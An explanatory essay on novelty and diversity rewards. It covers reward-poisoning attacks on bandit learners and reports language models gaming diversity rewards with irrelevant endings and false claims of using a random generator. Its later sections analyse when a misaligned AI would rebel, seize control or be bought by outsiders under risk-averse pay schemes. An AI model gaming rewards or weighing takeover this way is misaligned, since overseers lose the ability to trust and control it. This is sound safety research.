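Adding a similar photograph trap to three Atari games lowered LPM's score by less than 5% in two and hardly changed it in the third. EME, the strongest method in ordinary Space Invaders, lost its entire score in that game when the trap was added. LPM also began to score in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are extremely rare, within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

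Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, measure progress inside the model instead. Each observation pushes on the model's parameters, and their bonus is large when it pushes on parameters that recent observations have been moving consistently. Noise pushes in a different direction each time, so its effects cancel out. They tested the bonus on images whose labels were up to 75% random. A learner that chose what to study by prediction error concentrated on the noisiest images and did 23% worse over the course of training than one that chose at random. A learner using the new bonus did only as well as random choice.

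In their other experiment, which had no television, a learner had to pass through two to six rooms and could see only a small area in front of it. Whenever it turned, it saw a new part of the room that it could not have predicted, so learners rewarded for prediction error spent much of their time turning. In the six-room version, the prediction-error bonus was hardly better than no bonus, while learners with Blad and colleagues' bonus still reached the goal. An ordinary limited field of view can therefore have the same effect as a noisy television.

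*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) used a different kind of bonus, based on how states follow one another over time. The learner also coped with a noisy region, and it covered an entire grid of 256 by 256 cells.

### An endless supply of lessons

The televisions in these tests showed noise or random photographs, which give a learner no way to improve its prediction of the next picture. A television that taught something would be harder to resist. The following derivation uses LPM's bonus and assumes that the learner visits each situation once between updates, and that the second network estimates the old error exactly. The bonuses for one situation are then differences between successive errors, so they add up to

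log(first error) − log(last error).

If the error falls from 1 to a minimum of 0.01, the total reward is 4.6, however many visits that takes. A thousand unrelated situations with the same errors give 4,605. Learning progress therefore gives the learner the same kind of utility as the collector, because the reward from each thing it learns is limited but the total is not. Random pictures no longer count as new kinds, but new facts do, so a screen that showed an endless series of unrelated, learnable facts could hold the learner indefinitely, whether or not the facts were useful.

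Blad and colleagues acknowledge that their bonus can't distinguish learning that helps with the task from mere memorization. Lidayan and colleagues raise a similar concern about rewards for information gain, which can distract a learner when there are many irrelevant things to find out. They define the value of information as the extra task reward that the best possible learner could expect from having it. Irrelevant facts have no value under this definition, but a designer who could calculate this value would already know a great deal about the task.

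Viteri and colleagues show that a learner can also go wrong when the supply of information is limited. In their example, a machine has an alarm that may ring one day. At the start, the learner chooses permanently between finding out whether the alarm will ever ring and keeping a display that shows random digits and colours according to a rule it already knows. Over any period of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises their count-based bonus chooses the display. A learner rewarded for surprise also chooses the display, while one rewarded for information gain chooses to find out about the alarm.

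Some rewards for changing one's beliefs have a different fault, which is that a learner can earn more by learning less in smaller steps. Suppose four yes-or-no facts would identify one of sixteen equally likely possibilities. The learner can either get all four facts at once, or get three of them one at a time and never the fourth. One reward that Viteri and colleagues examine adds up how much the probability of each possibility changes. Learning all four facts at once moves one probability from 1/16 to 1 and fifteen from 1/16 to 0, for a total of 1.875. Learning a single fact halves the number of possibilities and always earns 1, so three facts in succession earn 3, and the learner prefers them to all four at once. Information gain ranks the options correctly, at 4 bits against 3, because in expectation it depends only on how uncertain the learner is at the beginning and the end.

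## How are exploration and diversity rewards attacked or gamed?

Nobody gained when televisions distracted curious learners, but an attacker could try to steer a learner that seeks novelty. Researchers have mostly studied such attacks on learners that repeatedly choose from a list of options, which is a simpler task than exploring a maze. Language models trained to give varied answers have a different problem that involves no attacker. They can learn to earn the reward for variety without producing the variety that the designers wanted.

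### Steering a learner by falsifying its rewards

Suppose a news site shows one article to each visitor. Its owner wants clicks but doesn't know how popular each article is. Computer scientists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines. A common solution is the upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB. In one version, the site gives each article i the following score at round t and shows the article with the highest score:

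average reward so far + 3σ√(ln t / N_i).

Here N_i is the number of times the site has shown the article, and σ measures how noisy the rewards are. The second term is a bonus for rarely shown articles. It resembles the count bonus β/√n, except that ln t makes it grow slowly while an article isn't being shown, so the site never permanently stops showing any article.

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) described the first attack on this rule that works without knowing how good the options really are. The attacker sees which option the learner chose and what reward it earned, and can change the reward before the learner records it. The attacker can make the learner choose an inferior option almost every time, using changes whose total size grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

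A simplified example shows why the attacker needs to change so little. Suppose readers click on article A 60% of the time and on article B 50% of the time, and the attacker wants the site to show B. The attacker deletes every click on A. A's average is then 0 and B's is about 0.5, so the site shows A only when A's bonus exceeds B's by about 0.5. With σ = 0.5, which suits rewards of 0 or 1, the site shows A about 120 times in a million rounds, and the attacker deletes about 73 clicks. In a billion rounds, those numbers rise to about 186 and 112.

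Adding fake clicks to B would take far more tampering. The attacker would have to raise B's click rate above 60%, which takes about 100,000 fake clicks per million rounds because the site would be showing B nearly every time. An attacker who instead lowers the rewards of B's rivals soon has little left to change, because the site hardly ever shows them.

Jun and colleagues also attacked a learner called ε-greedy, which usually picks the option with the best average reward but sometimes picks one at random. They tested both attacks only on toy problems, but warned that someone could use them to show voters slanted news or to push patients in a clinical trial towards one treatment.

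Any learner that trusts false rewards will learn the wrong thing, whether or not it gives a bonus to rarely tried options. The bonus offers surprisingly little protection. After one trial of an option, it is 3σ√ln t, which with σ = 0.5 reaches only 5.6 after a million rounds and 6.8 after a billion. If rewards can take any value, a single false report that puts an option more than 6.8 below its rival will keep the learner away from it for a billion rounds.

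*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) turns this into an attack that works without knowing how long the learner will run. Each time the learner returns to an unwanted option, the attacker pushes that option's average reward down further than before. The total change the attacker must make to the rewards grows with √ln T, where T is the number of rounds, and Zuo proved that no attack on UCB can succeed with much less. Attacking the usual ε-greedy learner requires a total change at least proportional to ln T, because its random choices keep bringing it back to the other options whatever rewards it has recorded. Zuo therefore suggests that UCB may be the easiest to exploit.

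### Later attacks and defences

An attacker can also change the learner's choices before they take effect, without altering the rewards. *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) showed that this too can control a UCB learner, with a total amount of manipulation that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, T. The paper also proposed a defence for a learner that knows an upper limit on that total. The learner's regret, the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best option, then grows no faster than the larger of that limit and ln T.

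Defences of this kind can work well against a small budget. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) tested one against Jun and colleagues' attack with a total budget of 25. Ordinary learners' regret climbed rapidly throughout, while the robust learners' regret grew slowly after the first few rounds.

However, a learner with more options is harder to protect. According to *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024), no algorithm choosing among K options over T rounds can guarantee regret below the order of √(KT) + KC against an attacker with budget C. The KC term reflects the damage from the attack, so doubling the number of options doubles the damage the same budget can do.

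The problem remains even if the learner knows that similar options have similar rewards. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023) studies a continuous range of options and finds that an attack adds regret of the order of

C^(1/(d+1)) × T^(d/(d+1)),

where d measures how many nearly best options there are to tell apart. With a budget of 100 and a million rounds, and ignoring constants, this is 100 at d = 0, 10,000 at d = 1 and 46,000 at d = 2. The paper proves that this rate cannot be improved.

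Low regret may also be the wrong goal. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) points out that when rewards can change arbitrarily over time, a learner can have low regret and still choose the option the attacker wants. The paper describes defences against this as under-explored.

### Supplying options instead of altering rewards

These attackers tamper with a learner's data or choices, which would also fool an agent that doesn't value variety. Someone who only supplies new options is more like the dealer who sold one recording under a hundred labels. In *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication*, Shin, Lee and Ok (2021) analysed a platform whose suppliers earn money when it selects their items and can register as many copies of an item as they like.

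Under the standard UCB rule, a supplier can provably always increase its expected income by registering more copies of its items. The rule treats every copy as a separate option and tries each at least once. If honest suppliers have registered ten songs and another supplier registers a million copies of a dull one, the dull song gets a million of the first 1,000,010 plays.

As a remedy, Shin and colleagues propose applying the rule twice. The platform first chooses a supplier by the average reward of that supplier's items, plus a bonus for suppliers it has rarely tried. It then chooses among that supplier's items in the same way. Extra copies no longer bring extra trials, and they make it harder for the platform to find the supplier's best item. But this works only if the platform knows who supplied each item. A supplier who registers each copy under a false name, like the bidder who pretended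 to be two people, gets the extra trials back.

A UCB learner tries an unfamiliar option because it might turn out to be good, and mostly abandons it if it isn't. A learner with a novelty bonus is rewarded just for reaching unfamiliar states, so someone supplying those states would not have to offer anything useful. No published experiment seems to have tested an adversary who feeds new states to such a learner. The closest result probably comes from the display of random digits in the paper by Viteri and colleagues, but nobody benefits when a learner chooses the display.

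The simplest informative experiment would add a second program to the maze with the television. This program would control the screen, losing a little reward for each new picture it showed and gaining reward for every step the learner spent watching. The researchers would compare this setup with a screen that showed equally many new pictures at random times, and with a maze that had no screen. For each kind of bonus, they would measure how many steps the learner watched per new picture and how much task reward it lost.

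By the earlier calculation for a television with many channels, each picture keeps the learner watching for about 100 steps if the task reward per step is a tenth of the count bonus for a first visit. The supplier therefore needs about 10,000 pictures to keep it watching for a million steps. Because the number of pictures grows in proportion to time, this attack takes much more effort than falsifying rewards, unless new pictures take almost no effort to produce.

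A real learner might be easier to keep at the screen, because it could learn that the screen usually gives reward and keep watching between pictures. A supplier that timed its pictures well could exploit this. The comparison with random timing would show whether an adversary is any worse than an ordinary noisy television. If the supplier were instead rewarded when the learner entered a particular room, the experiment would also test whether a trail of new pictures can lead the learner to a chosen place.

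### Rewarding language models for different answers

Engineers already give language models novelty rewards, partly because reinforcement learning for quality alone tends to make a model repeat a few safe answers. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists bonuses based on upper confidence bounds (UCB), random network distillation and differences in meaning.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, had a model write several answers to the same question and rewarded each answer by

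quality × diversity.

An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning, according to a trained classifier. If two of four jokes use the same pun, each of those two scores 2/3 and the others score 1. An answer that means the same as all the others earns nothing, however good it is.

They compared this with a cruder measure, the share of an answer's four-word strings that appear in no other answer. The table's count of distinct answers comes from an open-ended test of an 8-billion-parameter model, and its maths results come from a 4-billion-parameter model.

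| Reward | Distinct answers | Maths: first attempt correct (%) | Maths: at least one of 128 attempts correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5.28 | 14.3 | 50.2 |
| Quality only | 2.08 | 23.4 | 53.4 |
| Quality × new four-word strings | 3.59 | 22.5 | 54.5 |
| Quality × difference in meaning | 5.49 | 26.9 | 61.0 |

A diversity reward that counted four-word strings made the maths model less accurate on its first attempt than a reward for quality alone. Li and colleagues read its answers and found that it often switched to another language or added reflections on the problem's difficulty. In one example, it solved a geometry problem correctly, then wrote about which parts had been tough and what it had learned.

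Multiplying by quality didn't prevent this because the maths checker graded only the final answer. A correct answer gets the full quality score whatever comes after it, so the model can add any text that makes the response look different.

Judging differences by meaning seems to be a clear improvement, but the classifier agreed with human judges on only 78% of held-out pairs for open-ended questions. Some of the sample answers also look less varied than they might seem. Before training, a 70-billion-parameter model asked to pick a number from 1 to 100 chose 53 all four times. After training, it chose 53, 73, 67 and 53, and in three of these answers it claimed to have used a cryptographically strong random number generator. The paper describes no such tool, so the claims are presumably false. Li and colleagues count the differing explanations as useful variety.

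### Correct answers with irrelevant endings

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, also judged differences by meaning, and their model found much the same trick. For a group of answers, they maximized

total quality + α ln det(L + I),

where L is a table of similarities between the answers, I is the identity matrix and α sets how much diversity matters. For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is 4 − s². The diversity term therefore rises from α ln 3 when the answers are identical to α ln 4 when they have nothing in common.

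A diversity reward based on the determinant is harder to game with a few clusters of answers than one based on average distance. Asked 100 times to recommend a city, a model trained only for quality named Tokyo 97 times. A model trained on average distance named New Orleans or Asheville 85 times, because two groups of answers that are far apart have a high average distance. A model trained on the determinant named 11 different cities, although it still named Budapest 45 times.

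On school maths problems, Chen and colleagues at first checked only the final answer. The model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text. After correctly counting a girl's coins, for example, it started on an unrelated question about powers of 5. The researchers tried to make irrelevant text earn less by multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the question and the response. The model then added irrelevant text that resembled the question. After working out the length of a man's lunch breaks, for example, it calculated how long he walked his dog.

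Having another model score the whole response, instead of checking only the final answer, worked. With that reward, the chance that at least one of ten answers was right rose from 87.9% to 91.2%, while first-attempt accuracy stayed about the same, going from 76.8% to 76.3%. But this remedy loses the main advantage of a simple answer checker, which is that a model can't raise its score by making a wrong answer sound good.

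All these diversity rewards have a ceiling. Li and colleagues' measure never exceeds 1, and Chen and colleagues' bonus for a single answer never exceeds α ln(k + 1) in a group of k answers. Nobody could exploit either by promising astronomically many new kinds, but a model could still reach the ceiling with easily produced imitations.

### Paying for diversity only above a quality threshold

Another approach is to give no credit for diversity unless an answer is good enough. In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a model writes six answers to each question, and each answer earns

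quality reward + 100 × gate × distance + penalties.

The gate is 1 if the answer's quality reaches a threshold based on the original model's answers to the same question, and 0 otherwise. The distance is from the answer to the nearest of the other five, so an answer that nearly copies one of them gets little reward for distance, even if it is far from the rest. The penalties are for excessive length, the wrong language and bad formatting.

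The trained model named 40 different shades of blue when asked for one 100 times, while the original named 18. Its average score on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. Rewarding diversity alone produced the most diverse version the researchers tried, but its accuracy collapsed when they prompted it for varied answers. Leaving out the penalty for mixing languages also lowered quality in some cases.

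The gate did not always preserve quality. When the model could reason before answering, its diversity on one benchmark rose from 0.258 to 0.800, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. An example suggests how this might happen. Asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The trained model gave six different titles, including *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger*, *The Midnight Library* and *The Night Fire*, a Michael Connelly crime novel that does not often appear in such lists.

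For problems with a right answer, several methods reward diversity only when the answer is correct. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) does this and caps the bonus, because diversity is much easier to achieve than correctness on a hard problem. *CDE* limits its curiosity bonus to a fraction of the ordinary reward. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) compares only valid outputs with each other and rewards each for how much it adds to the group's diversity.

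*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) measures how surprising a correct solution is to a frozen copy of the model. The frozen copy keeps the standard of novelty from drifting during training, but an odd phrase also keeps counting as novel however often the model uses it. The method partly offsets this by comparing each solution with other correct solutions to the same problem, so a trick they all use earns nothing extra.

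### Keeping the explorer separate

A novelty bonus can still harm a model even when only correct answers receive it. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) gave a language model 1 point for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one, and added a novelty bonus only for correct solutions. Giving the bonus for every solution had made training unstable, because the model could earn reward by "generating novel garbage". If wrong answers also receive the bonus and it can exceed 2, a strange wrong answer can score more than an ordinary correct one.

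Even with the restriction, adding the bonus directly lowered a small model's average maths accuracy from 45.6% to 45.1%. It also lowered scores on tests of general abilities to below their level before training. Punjwani and Goldblum attribute this to the narrow reward, which doesn't fall when a model forgets things unrelated to maths.

They therefore gave the novelty bonus to a separate model, the explorer, which nobody would ever use directly. The method works in rounds:

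1. The explorer trains with the novelty bonus and produces many solutions.
2. A filter removes solutions that are wrong, too long or repetitive, and keeps only the shortest remaining one for each problem, up to 500 in total.
3. A second model, the student, learns to imitate these solutions.
4. The student then trains with a reward for correctness only, and becomes the starting point for the next round.

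With the same number of training steps, the student reached 51.8% accuracy. At least one of its 64 attempts was right 83.0% of the time, compared with 74.6% for a model trained without a novelty bonus. Keeping the shortest solution should also remove most of the irrelevant endings that Chen and colleagues found, since padding makes a solution longer.

The filter doesn't check whether the reasoning in a solution supports the answer, so it can miss flaws. The novelty bonus typically made the explorers' reasoning support their answers less well, although the effect was mild by the last round.

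## Would a taste for variety undo the safety gained from risk-averse AIs?

Some researchers want to deliberately give AIs diminishing returns. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill (2026) consider a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, such as making paperclips. It might rebel and try to seize control of the world because it has little to lose. To give it something to lose, Thornley and MacAskill suggest that developers pay the AI for its work and, with some vetting, let it spend the money as it likes.

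If the AI values resources linearly and thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, developers have to offer it more than half the universe to dissuade it. They would not want to give up that much, and the AI would be unlikely to believe the promise. Thornley and MacAskill therefore propose training AIs to treat resources, such as money and computing power, as having diminishing marginal utility. A misaligned AI would then prefer a modest amount that it will probably receive to a risky attempt to seize everything. Developers would still try to give the AI good goals, with its risk aversion as a failsafe in case they did not succeed.

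An AI that values variety could be a problem for this plan, because diminishing returns on each good don't guarantee diminishing returns on money.

### The price of cooperation

Thornley and MacAskill recommend the collector's utility function, applied to wealth in dollars instead of copies of a record:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), with α = 0.01 as the main example.

Suppose a failed rebellion leaves the AI with nothing and a successful one brings it any amount of wealth, however large. The AI gives a rebellion a 50% chance of success, so its expected utility is at most 0.5. If the AI cooperates, it thinks there is only a 51% chance that the developers will keep their promise to pay x dollars. Cooperation is better when

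0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which requires x to be more than about $393. (Thornley and MacAskill say $394.) This is the present value of all future wages. If the AI discounts the future at 10% a year, it comes to about 10 cents a day.

More generally, if q is the AI's probability of receiving the payment and p its probability of winning a rebellion, the developers have to offer more than

(1/α) × ln(q / (q − p)).

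No payment works if p is at least as large as q. It could therefore be impossible to make a deal with an extremely powerful AI, and Thornley and MacAskill hope that weaker AIs will have helped to solve the problem by the time one exists.

They prefer constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) to other forms of caution for four reasons. It puts a ceiling on utility, without which some prize would always be large enough to tempt the AI. A CARA agent doesn't become bolder as it gets richer. Trainers can tell which choices are correct without knowing what the AI already owns or expects to receive. The AI also has no obvious reason to abandon these preferences, since they satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility and don't expose it to the usual money pumps. Some cautious agents would accept a long series of independent gambles even though they would refuse each one alone, but a CARA agent that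 dislikes each gamble also dislikes the series.

Thornley and MacAskill admit that the preferences still look odd, because the AI prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. But if α were much larger, the AI would be too cautious, and would steal $10 with a 99% chance of success instead of cooperating for a 51% chance of $394.

### What variety does to the price

Now suppose the AI has this utility function for each of N kinds of good and adds up the results. Suppose also that all kinds cost the same and that its wages can buy any amount of each. Then, by the earlier calculation for a collector's budget, the AI's risk aversion over money falls to α/N, so the payment needed to prevent a rebellion is N times as large.

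| Kinds | Risk aversion over money | Payment if p = 50% and q = 51% | The same as a daily wage | Payment if p = 10% and q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | $393 | 11 cents | $12 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | $39,300 | $11 | $1,180 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | $3.93 million | $1,080 | $118,000 |
| 1 million | 0.00000001 | $393 million | $108,000 | $11.8 million |
| Unlimited | 0 | 98% of the prize | | 11% of the prize |

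Thornley and MacAskill discuss an AI with the risk aversion in the third row, though its risk aversion doesn't come from valuing variety. It is almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, so it seems hardly cautious about small sums. They calculate that it would cooperate for about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, and they expect a day of superintelligent labour to be worth much more than that. So the proposal could still work for an AI with a taste for 10,000 kinds of good.

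Paying AIs that have a taste for variety could still be expensive. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying every running copy of an AI separately, in case the copies don't care about each other's wages. They estimate that the 10-cent wage is about a thousandth of what leading companies charge for the same amount of output in 2026. A taste for 1,000 kinds would therefore raise the wage to the full price customers pay, and a taste for 10,000 kinds would raise it to ten times that price.

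With unlimited kinds, the AI's utility is linear in money, so no fixed payment is enough to outweigh every prize. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that its developers will keep their promise, they would have to promise about $980 billion to outweigh a 50% chance of a trillion dollars, and ten times as much for a prize ten times as large.

Vetting what the AI buys makes the problem worse. Suppose wages can buy only M of the N kinds, but a successful rebellion would provide all of them. Cooperation is then worth at most qM, while rebellion can be worth pN. If the AI thinks it has a 51% chance of receiving its wages and a 50% chance of rebelling successfully, no wage is high enough once the developers forbid more than about 2% of the kinds. A paperclip maker wouldn't mind these restrictions as long as it could buy paperclips, but an AI that values variety loses something with every kind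 it cannot have. More trust helps a great deal with this too. If the AI is 90% sure of its wages and gives rebellion only a 10% chance, the developers can forbid almost 89% of the kinds.

### Does training limit the total or each good?

Thornley and MacAskill have a good reply to much of this. They want to train the AI's utility over resources, whatever its final values turn out to be. An AI with 100 kinds and α = 0.01 for each would quickly make a mistake in this training. Offered a choice between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100, it would gamble, because it values the gamble at $49.88, whereas the target AI values the gamble at $38 and takes the $40. Training would correct the AI until its total returns on money diminished fast enough, which with 100 kinds means raising α to 1 for each.

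Thornley and MacAskill also explain why training an AI to be cautious should change what it wants, and not just how it answers. An AI that values paperclips linearly, knows that each dollar buys the same number of them, and acts rationally must be indifferent to risk in money. Training it to be cautious therefore has to change its values, give it false beliefs about money, or make it irrational. False beliefs and irrationality would hurt its performance elsewhere in training, so Thornley and MacAskill conjecture that its values are the most likely to change.

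Even if they are right, the training fixes how the AI values money only while money buys the same things. Suppose 100 kinds of goods are on sale during training, and inventors later add another 100. If the AI values each new kind as much as each old one, its risk aversion falls from 0.01 to 0.005, and the payment rises from $393 to $786. If the number of kinds doubled every year, the payment would pass $400,000 after ten years, even though the AI's final values had not changed. Thornley and MacAskill grant that an AI's preferences will probably depend on what its wealth can achieve. Developers could repeat the training as new goods appeared.

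Goods that only enormous sums can buy are harder to deal with. Imagine two AIs that value the one kind of good that small sums can buy in the same way. The second AI also values 100 other kinds that only a ruler of the world could have. Both AIs make the same choice in every small gamble, so no amount of low-stakes training can distinguish them. But a successful takeover could give the second AI a utility of 101, while its wages can never give it more than 1. Even if it were certain of its wages, it would rebel if it thought a takeover had more than about a 1% chance of success.

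One of Thornley and MacAskill's training methods might at least give developers a warning. Developers would offer the AI real choices, such as $4 for certain or an even chance of $10, and then let it spend what it won. They could watch whether it kept buying the same thing or spread its money over more and more kinds of goods. They could vary the goods on sale as well as the size of the prizes.

### From small stakes to large ones

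Caution that AIs learn from small gambles has to carry over to the largest ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this with hypothetical choices in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained small language models on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offered them choices with stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. One option, "Cooperate", gave a better chance of a smaller prize, and another, "Rebel", a worse chance of a vast one.

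Before training, their main model chose to cooperate about 2% of the time when the stakes were astronomical. Training on worked examples of cautious answers raised the rate to around 70%, training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%, and adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran raised it to 39%. That is a large effect from such small gambles, but *Can risk aversion learned at low stakes generalize to…*, the team's forum post about the work, reports that even the best models chose to rebel about a third of the time.

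The astronomical prizes offered more resources, not a wider range of goods. Since 10^70 dollars makes little sense in today's economy, the researchers told the models to imagine a correspondingly huge quantity of resources. To test for a taste for variety, they could offer two rebellions with equal odds of success, one bringing more of what the model can already buy and the other bringing things it has never had. If the second tempted the models more often, the results for money alone would overstate how safe they are.

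The tests do include a few different goods. Zhang and colleagues found that caution about the model's own money partly carried over to hours of computing time, lives saved and a user's money. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues tried to teach caution as a general trait in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026). They wrote a description of a cautious character, including the formula with α = 0.01, and trained four models to behave without the description as they would with it. In two of the models, both from Google's Gemma family, caution carried over strongly to computing time but more weakly to lives and another user's money.

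Weak caution about a user's money may be acceptable, because Thornley and MacAskill want the AI to be cautious about its own resources. They compare it to a hedge fund trader whose bonus encourages bolder choices with the fund's money. It is more worrying if the AI is more cautious about some of its own resources than others. For example, an AI that is cautious about dollars but not about computing time may refuse a large sum of money but still gamble to get a data centre.

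The wording of the character description matters for the same reason. One line has the model affirm that "money, compute, and other assets have steeply diminishing marginal utility for me." This could mean that returns diminish on the AI's total wealth, or on each asset separately. The formula uses total wealth, at least for anything with a dollar price, but a model might learn the sentence better than the formula.

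The trait also had unintended effects. All four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, and one was too cautious in every test that offered a gamble just good enough to accept.

### Offers from outsiders

If developers can buy an AI's cooperation for $394, a criminal or another AI might be able to as well. Thornley and MacAskill answer that a risk-averse AI cares more about whether an offer is credible than about how large it is. The AI can check the developers' record of paying, whereas a stranger's offer might be a trick or a test. If the AI thinks the developers are 51% likely to pay $394 and the stranger is no more than 50% likely to pay, the stranger cannot win it over, however much they promise.

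This protection weakens as the number of kinds grows, unless wages rise too. An AI with 10,000 kinds would give up the developers' offer of a 51% chance of $394 for a 1% chance of about $20,300. With one kind, a 1% chance of any sum is worth at most 0.01 utils, compared with 0.5 for the developers' offer. The developers can restore the protection by paying $3.94 million instead of $394, but at lower wages a large enough promise can again outweigh the AI's doubt that it will be kept.

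An outsider who controls a kind of good that wages can't buy has a further advantage. Suppose the AI already has $400 worth of each of ten kinds. Another $400 in wages, spread over the ten, would add 0.06 utils, but $400 worth of an eleventh kind would add 0.98. If accepting the outsider's offer of the eleventh kind costs the AI only the next $400 in wages, it should accept whenever it thinks the chance of delivery is above about 6%. Paying the AI more for its work makes the problem worse, because the wages buy more of what it already has plenty of.

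The developers can protect themselves better by threatening to confiscate what the AI owns. Losing all ten kinds would lower its utility by 9.8 utils, so for the outsider's offer to be worth taking, the chance that the outsider delivers would have to be about ten times the chance of getting caught. This supports critics' argument, in online discussion of the proposal, that once the AI has some wealth, the fear of losing it does more to keep the AI loyal than its next wage, which makes the arrangement look less like a friendly bargain.

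The same critics argue that the developers are a danger to the AI, since a mistake or a change of policy could leave it with nothing. Over a long enough period, escaping might seem safer. Defenders reply that an AI with α = 0.01 cares about little beyond its next $400, which it would earn in forty days at $10 a day. But with 10,000 kinds, that sum becomes $4 million, which would take more than a thousand years to earn at the same wage. A taste for variety therefore gives the AI a reason to worry about the distant future unless its pay rises with the number of kinds.

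### Threats and disasters

Outsiders, such as a hostile state, could also threaten to destroy the AI's data centres and leave it with nothing unless it secretly helps with a takeover. Defenders of the proposal think the AI would usually refuse, because its developers can watch it more closely than the hostile state can, can stop its wages without launching an attack, and might have sent the threat themselves as a test.

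The AI also has to consider whether it could limit the damage if the state attacked. Giving in makes an attack less likely, but it may cost the AI the wages it would need to limit the damage. If refusing doubles the chance of an attack, while giving in triples the chance that the AI can't limit the damage, the AI should refuse. If nothing could limit the damage, this reason for refusing disappears. Even a very unlikely threat might then work, if the outcome was bad enough and giving in made it less likely.

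This matters because CARA utility is bounded above but not below. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that wants blue paperclips and hates red ones, with utility 1 − e^(−0.01s), where s is the number of blue minus the number of red. At 2,000 red paperclips and no blue ones, its utility is about −485 million. Suppose this disaster has a 20% chance of happening, and a successful takeover would prevent it. If rebelling has a 50% chance of success, it cuts the risk to 10%.

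Thornley and MacAskill show that the AI still cooperates, even though it seems that it should rebel. If it cooperates and the disaster happens, there is a 51% chance that it has its wages and can make 394 blue paperclips, which removes about 98% of the loss. The chance of a disaster without wages if it cooperates is 9.8%, slightly lower than the 10% chance of disaster if it rebels.

The argument works only if blue paperclips can make up for red ones. Suppose they are separate kinds, each with its own utility, and that wages can buy blue paperclips but cannot remove red ones. The blue ones then add at most 1 to a utility of −485 million. The AI faces a 20% chance of this disaster if it cooperates and a 10% chance if it rebels, so it rebels at any wage. If it could pay someone to destroy red paperclips, the original result would return. So an AI with many separate concerns is safe in this respect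 only if its wages can help prevent or offset each disaster it fears, and an adversary would do best to threaten it with a disaster for which this is impossible.

Rival goals can also undermine the AI's caution. One critic imagines that the AI must win a war to stop aliens from filling the universe with red paperclips. Resources are then nearly worthless to the AI until it has almost enough to win, when they become very valuable, so it has a reason to gamble. Goods with a high entry price have the same effect. If an AI has plenty of every cheap good and the next kind of good costs $1 million, it prefers an even chance of $1 million to $900,000 for certain. Defenders answer that the AI would stay cautious if smaller amounts had even a modest chance of helping. For goods, this means developers should ensure that some new kinds are always available in small amounts.

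### Can developers keep such an AI satisfied?

Another approach is to find out what an AI wants and give it as much of that as developers can easily provide. In Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, published in March 2026, Alex Mallen argues that developers should do this for as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. For example, an AI might want only a high score on each task, which takes almost nothing to provide. Mallen compares such a desire to hunger, which good people feel too, but which can make people steal if they have no honest way to eat.

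Developers find the right reward by offering the AI a choice between a guaranteed reward and, say, a 99% chance of whatever easily provided thing it wants most. They adjust the guaranteed reward until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two, then give it that reward whenever it appears to cooperate. Mallen assumes that the AI's desires start afresh with each task, as they would if it cared only about its score on the current task. Without changes, the method doesn't work for desires that carry over from one task to another.

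A taste for variety across tasks is a desire of that sort. If the AI is like the collector, 100 new recordings after its first task are worth 63.2 utils to it. Getting the same 100 again is worth only 23.3 utils after the second task and 8.6 after the third. To keep the AI equally satisfied, the developers have to find 100 new recordings every time. Finding them might be easy if the AI counts any new sequence of notes as a new kind, but then anyone with a computer could make the same offer.

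Mallen expects adversaries to find it harder to win over an AI if its developers have already satisfied the desires that take little to satisfy. That is true of an AI that wants a fixed list of things. But if an AI values each new kind of thing as much as the last, even a thousand gifts from the developers won't make it value the next new kind any less when someone else offers it.

Satisfying the AI's easy desires can also give the hard ones more influence. Mallen gives the example of an AI whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% a desire for power. Once the developers have satisfied the first part, the desire for power has more influence over what the AI does, although the AI still doesn't want to lose its rewards by getting caught. An AI that values variety could be in a similar position without any separate desire for power. After it has had every kind of thing that the developers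 can easily supply, the only new kinds left are those that are hard to supply or forbidden.

Developers would therefore want to know how many kinds an AI values before relying on either proposal, but asking the AI may not be enough. When Mallen tried the procedure on Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus, with charitable donations as the reward, the model generally denied having preferences of its own.
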